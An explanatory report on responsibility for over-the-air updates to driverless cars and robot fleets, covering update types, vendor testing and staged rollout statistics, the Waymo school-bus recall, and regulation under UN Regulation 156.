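# Responsibility for Remote Software Updates to Fleets of Autonomous Machines

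## Remote updates and the parties who answer for them

A remote software update, or over-the-air (OTA) update, is a change to a machine's software, settings, maps or learned models delivered over a network. Phones and laptops have been updated this way for many years, and cars, warehouse vehicles and factory robots increasingly are too. Updating these vehicles and robots can change how heavy objects move among people. A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver, using an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions. A driver-assisted car can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches, but a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Industrial robots range from welding arms on a factory floor to wheeled carriers that move around a warehouse.

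The vendor is the company that makes or maintains a machine's software and can send updates to it. One release can change thousands of machines already in other people's garages, streets and warehouses. A person who walks past one of them the next morning had no part in the change and often does not know about it. The central problem is that the party able to change the machine is often not the party beside it when it acts.

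### What a remote update can change

A release for a driverless car usually changes several parts at once. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) lists code, detailed maps, sensor calibrations, learned models and driving policies as parts that have to change together. Code is the instructions that engineers write. A learned model is a neural network whose behavior comes from training on data. It is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, and replacing them changes the behavior without any edit to the code. Parameters are single values such as a following distance, a top speed or a grip force.

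Feature flags are settings that turn on functions already installed on a machine. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend using them to introduce a new driving model gradually, by city, weather or time of day. A flag can widen a machine's operating scope, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks in which it may work. For example, an engineer can change a flag so that a fleet that used to pull over in heavy rain drives through it.

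A change to a model's weights can alter how a car drives years after it was sold. In September 2026, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began sending a new driving model to cars from the 2022 to 2025 model years (AutoLab, *OTA情报局*, 2026). Li Auto had trained the original model for its own chip, which is more than twice as powerful as the computers in the older cars. Its engineers therefore used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one and keeps most of its abilities. The release, which also added wallpapers, gave three-year-old cars a system that changes lanes at junctions differently, passes pedestrians differently and parks in spaces without painted lines.

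Robots have more parts that must match. Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) works through a made-up release for robots that open vials in a laboratory. The package has to specify the model weights, the processing of camera images, the units in which the model expresses movements, the controller's code and gains (the numbers that set how hard a motor corrects an error), the motor firmware and the hardware versions it supports. Each robot also needs its own calibration. If new weights arrive while the robot still interprets movements in the old units, it will move in unintended ways even if the new model is better. The monograph therefore treats the whole compatible configuration, not just the model, as the thing to validate.

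Vendors increasingly run robot models on their own servers, which receive the robot's observations and send back actions, so a model can change without any update to the machine. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that a provider can replace such a model with another under the same name, on its own schedule and without breaking any promise. They know of no documented robot incident with this cause. Still, a site that depends on a cloud model has nothing to install, and so no obvious point at which to decline a change.

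A further case, still mostly in research, is the robot that updates itself from its own experience after delivery. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for doing this. Most humanoid robots today change their behavior after leaving the factory only when the vendor sends an update. If self-updating machines become common, engineers will not have chosen every change individually, and two robots of the same model and version may behave differently.

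### Security patches and behavior-changing updates

Security patches and behavior-changing updates are easy to tell apart in principle. A security patch fixes a vulnerability and is supposed to leave everything else unchanged. After a behavior-changing update, the machine may act differently in the same situation, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The industry usually classifies updates by the layer of software they touch, which does not help much in assigning responsibility. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) gives the common split between firmware updates, which alter the operating system and core software and typically carry safety patches, and application updates, which alter entertainment, navigation and user interfaces. A firmware update to a brake controller may change how the car stops or may change nothing a driver could notice, but it is classified as firmware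 either way.

Some updates clearly leave driving functions alone. In August 2026, Changan Mazda sent its EZ-60 model an update that added 15 apps and did not change automated driving or chassis control, according to Gasgoo's *Changan Mazda EZ-60 pushes new OTA update, adds 15 applications* (2026). Updates that mix driving with other functions are at least as easy to find. Gasgoo's *Tank Launches OTA Evolution Month Upgrades for Multiple Models, Including Tank 300* (2026) reported that the off-road brand Tank began a campaign in November that combined assisted driving, vehicle control and the cockpit, for five models. Owners cannot tell from the name of such a campaign which parts will affect driving.

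The harder difficulty is that software components in a vehicle depend on one another through timing and message formats that are often undocumented. Bhattacharjee and Shi give the example of a new pedestrian-recognition network that might send its results to the planning software slightly earlier or later than the old one did, which might lead the planner to choose a different path. Delay alone can also change how a machine behaves. *Physical AI* describes a hypothetical robot controller that should act every 10 milliseconds but instead waits 100, while momentum and gravity keep moving the robot. A security patch that adds work for the same processor could in principle cause such a delay, even if it leaves the controller's code unchanged.

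A regression is a fault that a new version introduces into something that worked before. Since nobody intends a regression, the vendor's label for an update (security, bug fix, new feature) describes its purpose but doesn't show how the machine will behave. Only testing can show that, and a security hole may not allow time for it. Attackers can also target the channel that delivers the patch. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) warns that one compromised update could endanger millions of vehicles at once. Requiring a full safety review before every update would leave known holes open in the meantime, but exempting anything labeled as security would encourage vendors to overuse the label.

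### How often vendors send updates

China has the most detailed public counts, all for passenger cars. Between January and October 2025, 76.2% of new cars there could receive remote updates, according to ResearchInChina's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026*. The share of new cars with combined driver assistance, which steers and controls speed together, reached 70% in 2026, according to industry ministry figures in Gasgoo's *Combined Driving Assistance Penetration Hits 70%; Huawei Qiankun Exceeds 90%* (2026).

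The China Passenger Car Association counts changes to individual features each month. ChinaEVHome's *China Auto OTA Updates Hit 1,229 in Feb as Pace Moderates* (2026) reported that the association found 2,003 in January 2026 and 1,229 in February. The January peak came from a rush before the Lunar New Year. The count fell to 993 in March and 774 in April, according to ChinaEVHome's *China Sees 774 Vehicle OTA Updates in April* (2026).

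A second tally, in the Chinese trade magazine 汽车商业评论's *智能车的陷阱* (2026), records 505 releases from 74 brands for 297 car models in the first half of 2026, nearly double the 258 releases in the same period of 2025. Those releases contained 5,717 feature changes, of which 1,457 concerned driving, parking or active safety. The association's four monthly figures already add up to almost 5,000, so the two tallies probably count differently. The magazine warns that a rebuilt driving system and a small menu change can each count as one feature.

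The number of updates varies widely between carmakers. In 2025 BYD's two main product lines received about 200 updates in total, while in China Tesla sent 16, Toyota 8 and Volkswagen 5, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). BYD's total covers many models, so no single car received close to 200. A low count is not necessarily a bad sign. Xpeng, which builds its brand on automated driving, made only nine releases in the first half of 2026, and 汽车商业评论 notes that fewer versions and longer testing may improve each delivery of safety-related software. The numbers of failed updates, resulting complaints and rollbacks (returns to a previous software version) matter more for responsibility than update counts, but the magazine found no data on them for BYD, the most active company.

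Carmakers traditionally revised a model slightly every two years and replaced it after six or seven. Even the slower companies now update their cars more often. Dongfeng Nissan released the first update for its N7 sedan two months after launch and plans another every two to three months.

### The parties

"The vendor" often means a chain of firms. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, lists model providers, robot manufacturers, platform operators, integrators, cloud services and the businesses that deploy the robots. For cars, the chain also includes parts suppliers and telecom operators. The company whose name is on the machine may pass on a change that a supplier made.

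The owner holds title to the machine. For a private car, the owner is usually the driver or someone in the household; for a robotaxi, it may be the vendor. A site operator is the business that uses the machines or has them working on its premises, and it need not own them. An integrator installs robots at a site and assesses the risks of the whole installation, including fences, conveyors, grippers and walkways, because an arm that is harmless in an open hall can crush someone against a rack.

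Regulators are the public authorities for vehicles, roads, products and workplaces. Bystanders are everyone else within reach of a machine, such as pedestrians, cyclists and delivery drivers crossing a loading dock. They have signed no contract and receive no release notes. A driverless vehicle may have nobody on board to act on their behalf. The nearest person with any influence over it may be a remote assistant, who responds to requests from the vehicle but does not drive it.

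Robots-as-a-service (RaaS) changes who holds these roles. A business subscribes to robots, and the vendor usually still owns and maintains them and controls their software. Biba's *What Is Robotics as a Service (RaaS)?* distinguishes leases by time, such as by the month, from leases by task, in which the customer pays for each item the robot picks or carries. The appeal is mostly financial. A 2021 market estimate put the upfront cost of automating a warehouse with 50 to 100 robots at $2 million to $4 million. The warehouse-robot company Locus Robotics includes software and hardware updates and round-the-clock support in its subscription.

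Many customers buy some robots and rent more for the holiday peak. The same aisle can therefore hold two identical machines, one owned by the warehouse and one by the vendor, with different rights applying to each machine's next update.

### Four decisions about every update

Separating four decisions that people tend to treat as one makes responsibility easier to trace: releasing an update, permitting it, accepting it, and answering for its effects.

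The vendor decides whether to release an update. Its engineers may first test the new software in shadow mode, in which it runs on a machine without controlling anything while they compare its choices with those of the old version. They may then use a staged rollout, which begins with a small canary group of machines and widens if nothing goes wrong.

The power to permit an update belongs to regulators, but in many cases they do not exercise it. Europe, Japan and others use type approval, in which a regulator approves a vehicle model before sale, and a later update can call that approval into question. In the United States, carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. China has gone further than most. Its industry ministry requires approval for updates to automated driving, partly so that carmakers cannot use them to conceal defects, according to S&P Global's *China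 mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates*. Driver-assistance updates nearly stalled in April 2025 under the new rules, and some carmakers resumed them in May, according to ChinaEVHome's *May 2025 OTA Updates in China's Vehicle Market* (2025). The requirement clearly slowed releases, but monthly counts do not measure whether it also kept bad updates off the road.

Accepting an update means allowing it onto a particular machine at a particular time. A car cannot safely install critical software while moving, so someone has to choose when to install it. For a private car, that person is often the owner, who presses a button on the screen. Owners commonly control only the timing, which is a much weaker power than deciding whether to install the update.

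Answering for an update can mean compensating injured people, explaining events to an investigator, or correcting the fault. For vehicles, the correction may be a recall, the legal procedure for fixing a safety defect. A remote update can carry out a recall, as it has for Waymo's robotaxis. Under EU law, anyone who later makes a "substantial modification" to a product can become responsible for it as its manufacturer.

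The table gives the usual position under four arrangements. National law and individual contracts move the entries, especially in the last two columns.

| Arrangement | Who releases | Who permits | Who accepts | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor owns and runs the fleet (robotaxi) | Vendor | Regulator, where the law or the operating permit covers the change; otherwise nobody outside the vendor | Vendor, as its own customer | Mainly the vendor, as maker, owner and operator |
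| Private person owns the car | Carmaker | Regulator, where type approval or an update rule applies; otherwise nobody outside the carmaker | Owner, though often only as to timing | Driver for the driving, while the car merely assists; carmaker for defects |
| Site rents robots (RaaS) | Vendor | Seldom a regulator in advance | Vendor, unless the contract gives the site operator a say | Site operator toward its workers; vendor as maker and usually as owner |
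| Site buys robots with software support | Vendor | Seldom a regulator in advance | Site operator, often with the integrator's advice | Site operator toward its workers; vendor for its software; integrator for the installation |

Robotaxis are the simplest case for an injured person because one company made the update, installed it and ran the vehicle. Rented robots are the most awkward case because the site operator employs the workers and owes them a safe workplace, yet the vendor may change the machines around them. A site operator that buys its robots has more say over when updates are installed, at least in principle, but it still cannot write or inspect the software.

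*SoK* argues for spreading accountability across the whole chain of firms rather than placing it on the final deployer. The practical case for starting with the deployer is that it is the easiest party to find and often has a direct duty to the injured person. But this works badly if the deployer can neither prevent the fault nor prove where it came from. As a remedy, *Physical AI* proposes keeping a record, for each change, of who approved it, which safety assumptions they reconsidered, and what evidence supports continued operation. Site operators seldom hold such a record. *RODEO* (2026), a proposal for managing robots from several vendors in one organization, observes that the operating logs typically sit on a vendor's proprietary servers or on the robot's own disk, often in a form that someone could alter or delete. A warehouse manager who has to explain an injury to an inspector may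 need to ask the vendor which version the robot was running that day.

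## How a vendor tests and releases an update

A vendor tests an update before it reaches most of a fleet, and does nearly all of this testing in-house. Engineers first work out what the change could affect and rerun old tests. They then try the new version on recorded data, in simulation and in shadow mode. If the results are good enough, the vendor releases the update in stages, monitors data from the updated machines and keeps the old version ready to restore. The fullest public accounts of this process concern driverless cars. A robot maker can follow the same steps, but its laboratory may be very different from the customer's warehouse.

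### What a change can affect

Change impact analysis means listing the requirements, hazards and earlier test results that a change could affect. With ordinary code, engineers can trace these connections. If someone edits the function that computes braking distance, engineers can search for every other function that uses it, and they need to rerun the tests for those functions.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that run on learned models, recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes. A change to the machine's body, its physical authority, the hazards it meets or its core behavior may call for a new evaluation of the whole system. The survey also warns against releasing a version just because its average benchmark score rose, since a higher average can hide a new failure in a rare situation.

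Learned models make this analysis much harder. Retraining can alter millions of weights at once, so there is no edited function to trace, and any output may shift a little. Engineers can compare the old and new models on examples, but they can't tell from the weights which situations the new model will handle differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that such systems may fail in routine driving as well as in rare cases. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. Retesting a retrained model only on unusual scenes would therefore leave out the conditions in which most crashes occur.

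A new model can also change what untouched code does. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The new method triggered an older feature meant to keep robotaxis out of the way of buses, and some robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An analysis of only the changed modules would probably have left out that feature.

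### Which old tests to rerun

A regression test checks that the new version can still do something the old version did. The number of tests grows quickly, because each may need repeating for every vehicle model and every combination of software versions, and owners who skip updates add more combinations. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for running the most informative tests first and leaving some out. Three of its authors work at General Motors. "CPS" stands for cyber-physical system, in which software controls physical machinery.

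The team built a simulated family of cars in Simulink, a standard tool for modeling control systems. Seven vehicles, from city cars to a pickup truck and a sports car, drove through 22 scenarios, 12 of which copied stretches of real road. The cars had two functions. Adaptive cruise control had to keep the car at least 20 meters behind the one in front, and lane keeping had to hold it within one meter of the center line of its path. After leaving out scenarios too straight to exercise lane keeping, the team had 224 tests, 133 for cruise control and 91 for lane keeping. The original software passed them all. The paper reports 59 hours of simulation for the full suite, but its figures for the two parts, about 15 hours for cruise control and 9.5 for lane keeping, add up to less than half of that.

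The method, called CRISP, records how close each test came to failure under the old software. A car that never got nearer than 25 meters has a margin of 5, and one that never got nearer than 50 has a margin of 30. After an update, CRISP runs the tests with the smallest margins first. It can also skip tests when the seven vehicles' margins in a scenario differ by no more than a threshold that engineers choose. It then runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies the result to the other six. On a copy of the Pacific Coast Highway, the margins differed by only 0.94, so at a threshold of 5 CRISP ran only the pickup truck.

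Bombarda and colleagues then wrote five updates that each made the software worse. One limited cruise control to a tenth of its braking force. Another cut its following distance from 20 meters to 10. The other three weakened lane keeping by limiting steering, reducing how far ahead the controller planned, or shrinking the signal for upcoming curves. Each update made between 7 and 46 tests fail.

On average, CRISP found its first failure on the third test, compared with the fifth or sixth in random order. An earlier method called AP-DISC, which looks for sudden jumps in the output signals, took only 1.6 tests. CRISP was better at moving all the failing tests earlier. On the usual score for this, where 1 is best, CRISP averaged 0.74, AP-DISC 0.69 and random order 0.49. CRISP's lead over AP-DISC was statistically significant but small. On the update that halved the following distance, CRISP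 did worse than random order, needing nine tests to find a first failure instead of about three, because the change was so large that the old margins no longer predicted the new behavior.

Skipping tests was riskier. At the highest thresholds, CRISP saved an average of 3.3 hours per update and found 78.8% of the failing tests. On the update that halved the following distance, it saved about 4 of 15 hours and found 95.6%, but on the lane-keeping update with the shorter planning horizon it found only 32%. The scoring was lenient because it counted a skipped test as found whenever the vehicle standing in for it failed.

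For a vendor, ordering the tests looks more useful than skipping some of them, because engineers can still run the whole suite and lose nothing. Saving three hours does not justify missing a fifth of the failures. Real regressions are also likely to be subtler than a car with a tenth of its normal braking. The tested functions used conventional controllers, and the method assumes that margins measured on the old software predict how the new software will behave. That is the most doubtful assumption when the update retrains a neural network.

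### Replay, simulation and shadow mode

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded sensor data through the new version and compare its outputs with the old version's. Replay is cheap and uses data from real roads, but the recorded traffic does not react to what the new version does. If the new version brakes where the old one did not, the car behind it in the recording still moves as it did originally.

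In simulation, other road users can respond to the vehicle. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo ran a candidate release through scenarios chosen for its operating scope, scored each run for collisions and serious injuries, and compared the totals with acceptance criteria. Each time Waymo began driverless operation, it also checked simulated results against test-track runs with the same software. Waymo's benchmark is a model of a sober human driver who is always watching the conflict.

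A simulator contains only situations that someone recorded or imagined. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) considers a hypothetical vendor whose simulations use 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has roughly a 37% chance of not appearing in those data. There may be a great many different events that rare, and a large fleet will keep encountering some of them.

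In shadow mode, the old version drives the car in live traffic while the new version only logs what it would have done. This shows whether the new version copes with today's roads and runs fast enough on the car's computer. It can't always show which version was right when they disagree. If the old version drives on where the new one would have braked, engineers can judge from the log whether braking was necessary. But if the old version brakes for a cyclist and the new one would not have, they can't observe what would have happened had the car kept going.

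*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a safety monitor that can override a car's driving software. Once the monitor intervenes, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, so their conclusion depends on the simulation model. Shadow mode is therefore weakest in cases where the new version is less cautious than the old one, which a safety reviewer would most like to settle.

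### Approving the release

Waymo has committed in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) to giving safety-relevant updates the same analysis it used for its first driverless launch. Twelve criteria guide the decision to release an update, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), a paper from inside the company, explains them. They include cybersecurity, compliance with traffic law, behavior near pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars stop where they block others. One criterion compares the predicted collision rate per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers and with earlier Waymo releases. The evidence combines tests of the candidate release with road data from earlier releases that behave similarly enough to it.

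A named specialist writes a report on each method, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also sets the release timetable for each city, the weather and roads the release covers, and the maximum number of miles the fleet may drive. Because expected harm is the rate of harm multiplied by the miles driven, the board can limit it by capping the miles even when it is unsure of the rate.

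No criterion outranks the others, although single events have blocked deployments. Waymo leaves its numerical targets out of the paper because it believes industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore see what the company measures but not what score would stop a release.

### Revising the safety argument

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim is supported by smaller claims, each backed by evidence. Assurance 2.0, a recent version of the approach, also requires "defeaters", specific reasons the argument might be wrong, which the vendor must answer or openly accept as remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a car whose driving comes from a single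 learned model. The paper is a collaboration between the University of Warwick and Wayve, a company that develops such models.

The main claim of a safety case should name the software and model versions it covers, the operating scope and the acceptable level of risk, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends. A case written for version 7 then does not cover version 8 until someone revises it. The survey also recommends that the case state in advance which changes would require new validation.

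Suppose a vendor replaces the network that recognizes pedestrians. Crash tests of the body and measurements of the brakes still hold because nothing they depend on has changed. Engineers have to redo the replay and simulation tests for pedestrian scenes because the old network produced those results. The update may also affect assumptions that are easy to miss, such as how quickly the network's results reach the planning software. An engineer would enter a possible delay as a defeater and measure it. The vendor can change the version number at the top only after checking every claim this way.

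Chen and colleagues note that building the argument by hand is slow and error-prone, particularly when the software changes quickly. They offer templates for breaking down claims and want software to assemble the argument from them. Templates help engineers remember a claim, but they can't supply good evidence for a network whose failures nobody can predict.

Waymo avoids some of the rewriting by basing its safety case mainly on its process. As Favarò and colleagues describe it, the case supports the conclusion that Waymo's approval method, applied consistently, will keep risk acceptable for the first release and for later ones. Each new version goes through the readiness review, but the larger argument does not change. This is practical for a company that updates often. When a bad release gets through, however, the company has to look for faults in the method as well as in the software.

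### Packaging, installing and rolling back

The vendor sends out the approved version as a signed package. It computes a short digital fingerprint of the package and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The vehicle checks the signature with the matching public key, which is often stored in a tamper-resistant chip. A valid signature shows who made the package and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that the software is good, because the vendor may have signed a package that contains its own mistakes.

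Many vehicles have two storage areas for software, known as A/B partitions. The current version runs from one while the update downloads into the other. After checks, the computer switches to the new version, and the old one stays in its partition. Updates can be gigabytes in size, so vendors often send only the differences between versions. Vehicles install updates while parked with enough charge, so a large fleet may take days or weeks to update.

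Code, maps, calibrations and models have to change together, so they share one version number. Otherwise, new planning software might look for a type of lane marking that the old map lacks. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend treating the whole set as one transaction. The vehicle finds the combination that fits its hardware, verifies the signatures, checks power and storage, and runs quick tests of data formats, delays and model accuracy. If anything fails, it keeps the entire old set. Some fixes need several parts to change at once. In 2025, Waymo changed both its code and its map to correct software that misjudged chains and gates, and installed the update at its depots.

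Rollback uses the same arrangement in reverse. The vehicle can return to the old version automatically if data from the new one cross a preset limit. However, rolling back restores every fault that the new version had fixed, including any security hole. The vendor's servers also have to support both versions for a while, since a car that returns to old software may no longer be able to read a new map format.

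### What a canary group can detect

After the canary group, the company releases the update to wider groups, often called rings. It might go from a few vehicles to one city and then to several. Automatic monitors compare updated vehicles with the rest and can halt the rollout if, for example, hard braking or computer restarts become more common.

Releasing an update to a canary group first works well for catching frequent faults. Bombarda and colleagues mention an update that left Jeeps without drive power. If a fault like that disables 3 cars in every 100, a canary group of 100 cars has about a 95% chance of including at least one disabled car.

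Rare events take far more driving to observe. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without seeing one is e^(−λm). This chance falls to 5% when λm is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). A vendor therefore needs to drive about 3/λ miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. If it sees none in m miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/m.

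Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations, dated from September 25 to November 14, 2025, linked to the fault in its release that let cars pass stopped school buses. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Over those seven weeks, that makes roughly 14.3 million miles and 0.84 citations per million miles. At that rate, a canary group would need to drive about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one citation. At 100,000 miles a week, that would take about 36 weeks, far longer than any vendor is likely to wait. The chance of a citation in the first week would be about 8%.

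The table applies the formula to events of different rarity. The event rate in the last row is close to the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers in the United States.

| How often the event happens | Miles for a 95% chance of seeing one | Canary group, 100,000 miles a week | Whole fleet, 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 miles | 3,000 | 5 hours | 15 minutes |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 3 weeks | 1 day |
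| 0.84 times in a million miles | 3.6 million | 36 weeks | 12 to 13 days |
| Once in 100 million miles | 300 million | 58 years | 3 years |

Waymo's experience fits the third row. The release was dated August, reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and caused its first known event on September 22. Nobody recognized a problem during the weeks of limited rollout, but one appeared within days of the wider release.

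The calculation rests on several assumptions, and the weakest is that 12 is the true number of events. It is certainly too low. The event of September 22 drew no citation, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that earlier ones had happened too. In Austin alone the school district documented 19 passings, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district had cameras on its buses, as Good Morning America reported, and a district without them would have counted fewer. The 19 are not a clean count of this fault either, because they go back to August and other causes can produce the same behavior. In January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*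 (2026). (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.)

Undercounting can shorten or lengthen the time the canary group needs. If the real rate was four times the citation rate, and the vendor's monitors catch every event, the group needs only about nine weeks. But if the monitors catch only one event in four, then after m miles with no alarm the vendor can conclude only that the real rate is probably below 12/m.

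The formula also treats all miles as alike. School buses stop for children only on school days and at certain hours, so a canary group that drove mostly at night would not test how the software handles them, however far it went. Encounters with buses would be a better unit than miles. An engineer who suspected the fault could have staged a few hundred in simulation, but nobody did suspect it, as far as the recall report shows. The formula also assumes a constant rate and independent miles, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates can break these assumptions. In this case the rate was not quite constant, because the repaired software began replacing the faulty version on November 5. Leaving out the miles driven on repaired software would raise the estimate somewhat.

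The monitors need detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad show that logging failures without their type can make software look safer than it is, even when analysts use the numbers cautiously. The type matters because a false alarm is much less likely to kill someone than a missed hazard. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version and operating conditions with each decision.

Widening the rings gradually has a statistical rationale. Salako and Muhammad summarize a scheme called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a vendor first allows a little driving, so that even a bad release can do only limited harm. Safe miles from that stage then justify a somewhat larger one. The scheme limits how many people encounter the software while little is known about it, but it doesn't reveal rare faults any sooner.

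### Small releases or large ones

Most engineers would rather send many small updates than a few big ones. The usual reasons, given by Bhattacharjee and Shi, are that a small release reaches the road sooner, does less damage if it fails, and leaves fewer possible causes to check when something goes wrong. Waymo's school bus repair shows how quickly an update can reach a fleet. Its safety committee chose a hotfix on October 30, the first cars had it on November 5, and all 3,067 had it by November 17.

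The argument against frequent releases is that the company must start collecting safety evidence again after each one. *Certified Control* (2021) gives 275 million miles as the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless car kills less often than a human driver, and notes that any change to the code invalidates the miles already driven. A company that drives two million miles a week and updates every two weeks collects four million miles per version. If a type of event never occurs in those miles, the company can conclude, with the same confidence, only that its rate is below 0.75 per million miles. A version that lasts a quarter of a year collects 26 million miles, which lowers that limit to about 0.12 per million, still more than ten times the human fatal-crash rate. Neither schedule gives a version enough miles to show that it causes fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

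Vendors therefore rely on the record of earlier versions, and how far they may do so is an open question in statistics. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a middle course between reusing all the earlier evidence and starting from nothing. The method takes the assessor's confidence that the new conditions are no worse than the old and works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. In the paper's example, the software stays the same and the season changes. With 90% confidence that summer is no harder than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

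*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that an assessor who counts an old version's safety record towards a new version can end up needing more test miles than one who ignores that record. In its example, the assessor is 80% sure that version B is no worse than version A, which has driven 69 million miles without a death. B may then need 170 million miles without a death to support the claim that A's 69 million supported. A's clean record mostly rules out the possibility that A was poor, and with it the cases where B merely improved on a poor A. The cases where A is good and B is worse remain, and only B's own miles can rule them out.

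Small releases are the better default, mainly because they make faults easier to find and repair. But twenty changes, each treated as minor and given only targeted tests, can add up to software that differs greatly from the version that last had a full evaluation. A vendor can guard against this by repeating the full evaluation at intervals, whatever the size of the latest change.

### Checks from outside the vendor

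At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This helps guard against wishful thinking by a project team, but all of these people work for the company that wants to release the software. Favarò and colleagues describe no outside body that approves each version.

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, found no systematic program of third-party tests for how autonomous vehicles behave in traffic. Consumer ratings such as Euro NCAP check crash protection and single features like automatic emergency braking, and companies publish only limited details of their own tests. Liu and colleagues propose a program that tests the vehicle as a black box, without access to its code. Testers can therefore repeat the same test on each software update without the vendor explaining what changed.

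The program has two parts. One resembles a driving test, with set scenarios such as following another car or reacting when someone cuts in, each at several levels of risk. The other places the vehicle in simulated traffic modeled on real driving and estimates its crash rate. To avoid simulating billions of uneventful miles, it makes dangerous moments more common than on real roads and gives the resulting crashes less weight. If a certain kind of cut-in is 100 times as frequent, each crash that follows one counts as a hundredth of a crash.

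*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's trial of the program on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system showed 6 of the 14 competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also found previously unknown dangerous situations. An open-source system is an easy test case, and a commercial robotaxi would surely do far better. The trial shows that outsiders can find serious faults without seeing the code, but not whether they could find one as rare as the school bus fault. For outsiders to test updates this way, a vendor would have to give them every candidate release before it went out.

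Without such a program, outside checks happen after release and mostly by chance. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus event. NHTSA learned of it from a media report and opened its investigation 25 days after the event. By then, most of the fleet had been running the release for about a month.

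## When a regulator must approve an update or be told of it

US federal law gave NHTSA no right to examine Waymo's August release before it went out. In China, a company that sent new driving software to driverless cars would have needed a permit. In Europe and Japan, whether the company asked the regulator first would have depended on its own judgment of whether the change affected its approval.

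To compare the three systems, suppose a carmaker sells a driver-assisted car in Germany, China and the United States, and runs robotaxis in San Francisco on related software. Its engineers retrain the network that decides when to change lanes. The buttons, the permitted roads and the top speed stay the same, but the car now accepts a smaller gap. When it travels at 100 km/h and another car approaches from behind in the next lane at 130 km/h, the old network waits for a gap of at least 60 meters, while the new one moves over with 40.

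Suppose also that the rule behind the car's approval forbids any lane change that would force the approaching car to brake harder than 3 m/s². The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so a driver who takes one second to react loses 8.3 meters before braking. To avoid contact, that driver then has to brake at Δv²/2d, where Δv is the closing speed and d is the remaining distance. That is about 0.7 m/s² with the old network and 1.1 m/s² with the new one. The new network stays far inside the limit, but drivers behind have to brake over 60% harder.

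### UN Regulation No. 156

The main international rule on vehicle updates is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or R156, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to the software company itemis. It covers cars, trucks, trailers and tractors, and it applies to updates made in a workshop as well as over a network.

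A national approval authority assesses a company before approving any of its vehicles under R156. The company must show that it has a software update management system (SUMS), a set of procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can check the company at any time and withdraw the certificate, although vehicle approvals stay valid if the certificate merely expires. R156 sets out what the procedures must achieve. The international standard ISO 24089, published in 2023, gives guidance on how to achieve it, as UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains.

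Once the company has a certificate, it judges each update itself. Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, its engineers have to identify other systems that depend on the updated one and confirm that the new software fits each target vehicle. They then assess whether the update changes any parameter on which a type approval is based, whether it adds or alters functions compared with the approved vehicle, and whether the existing test results still apply to the vehicle.

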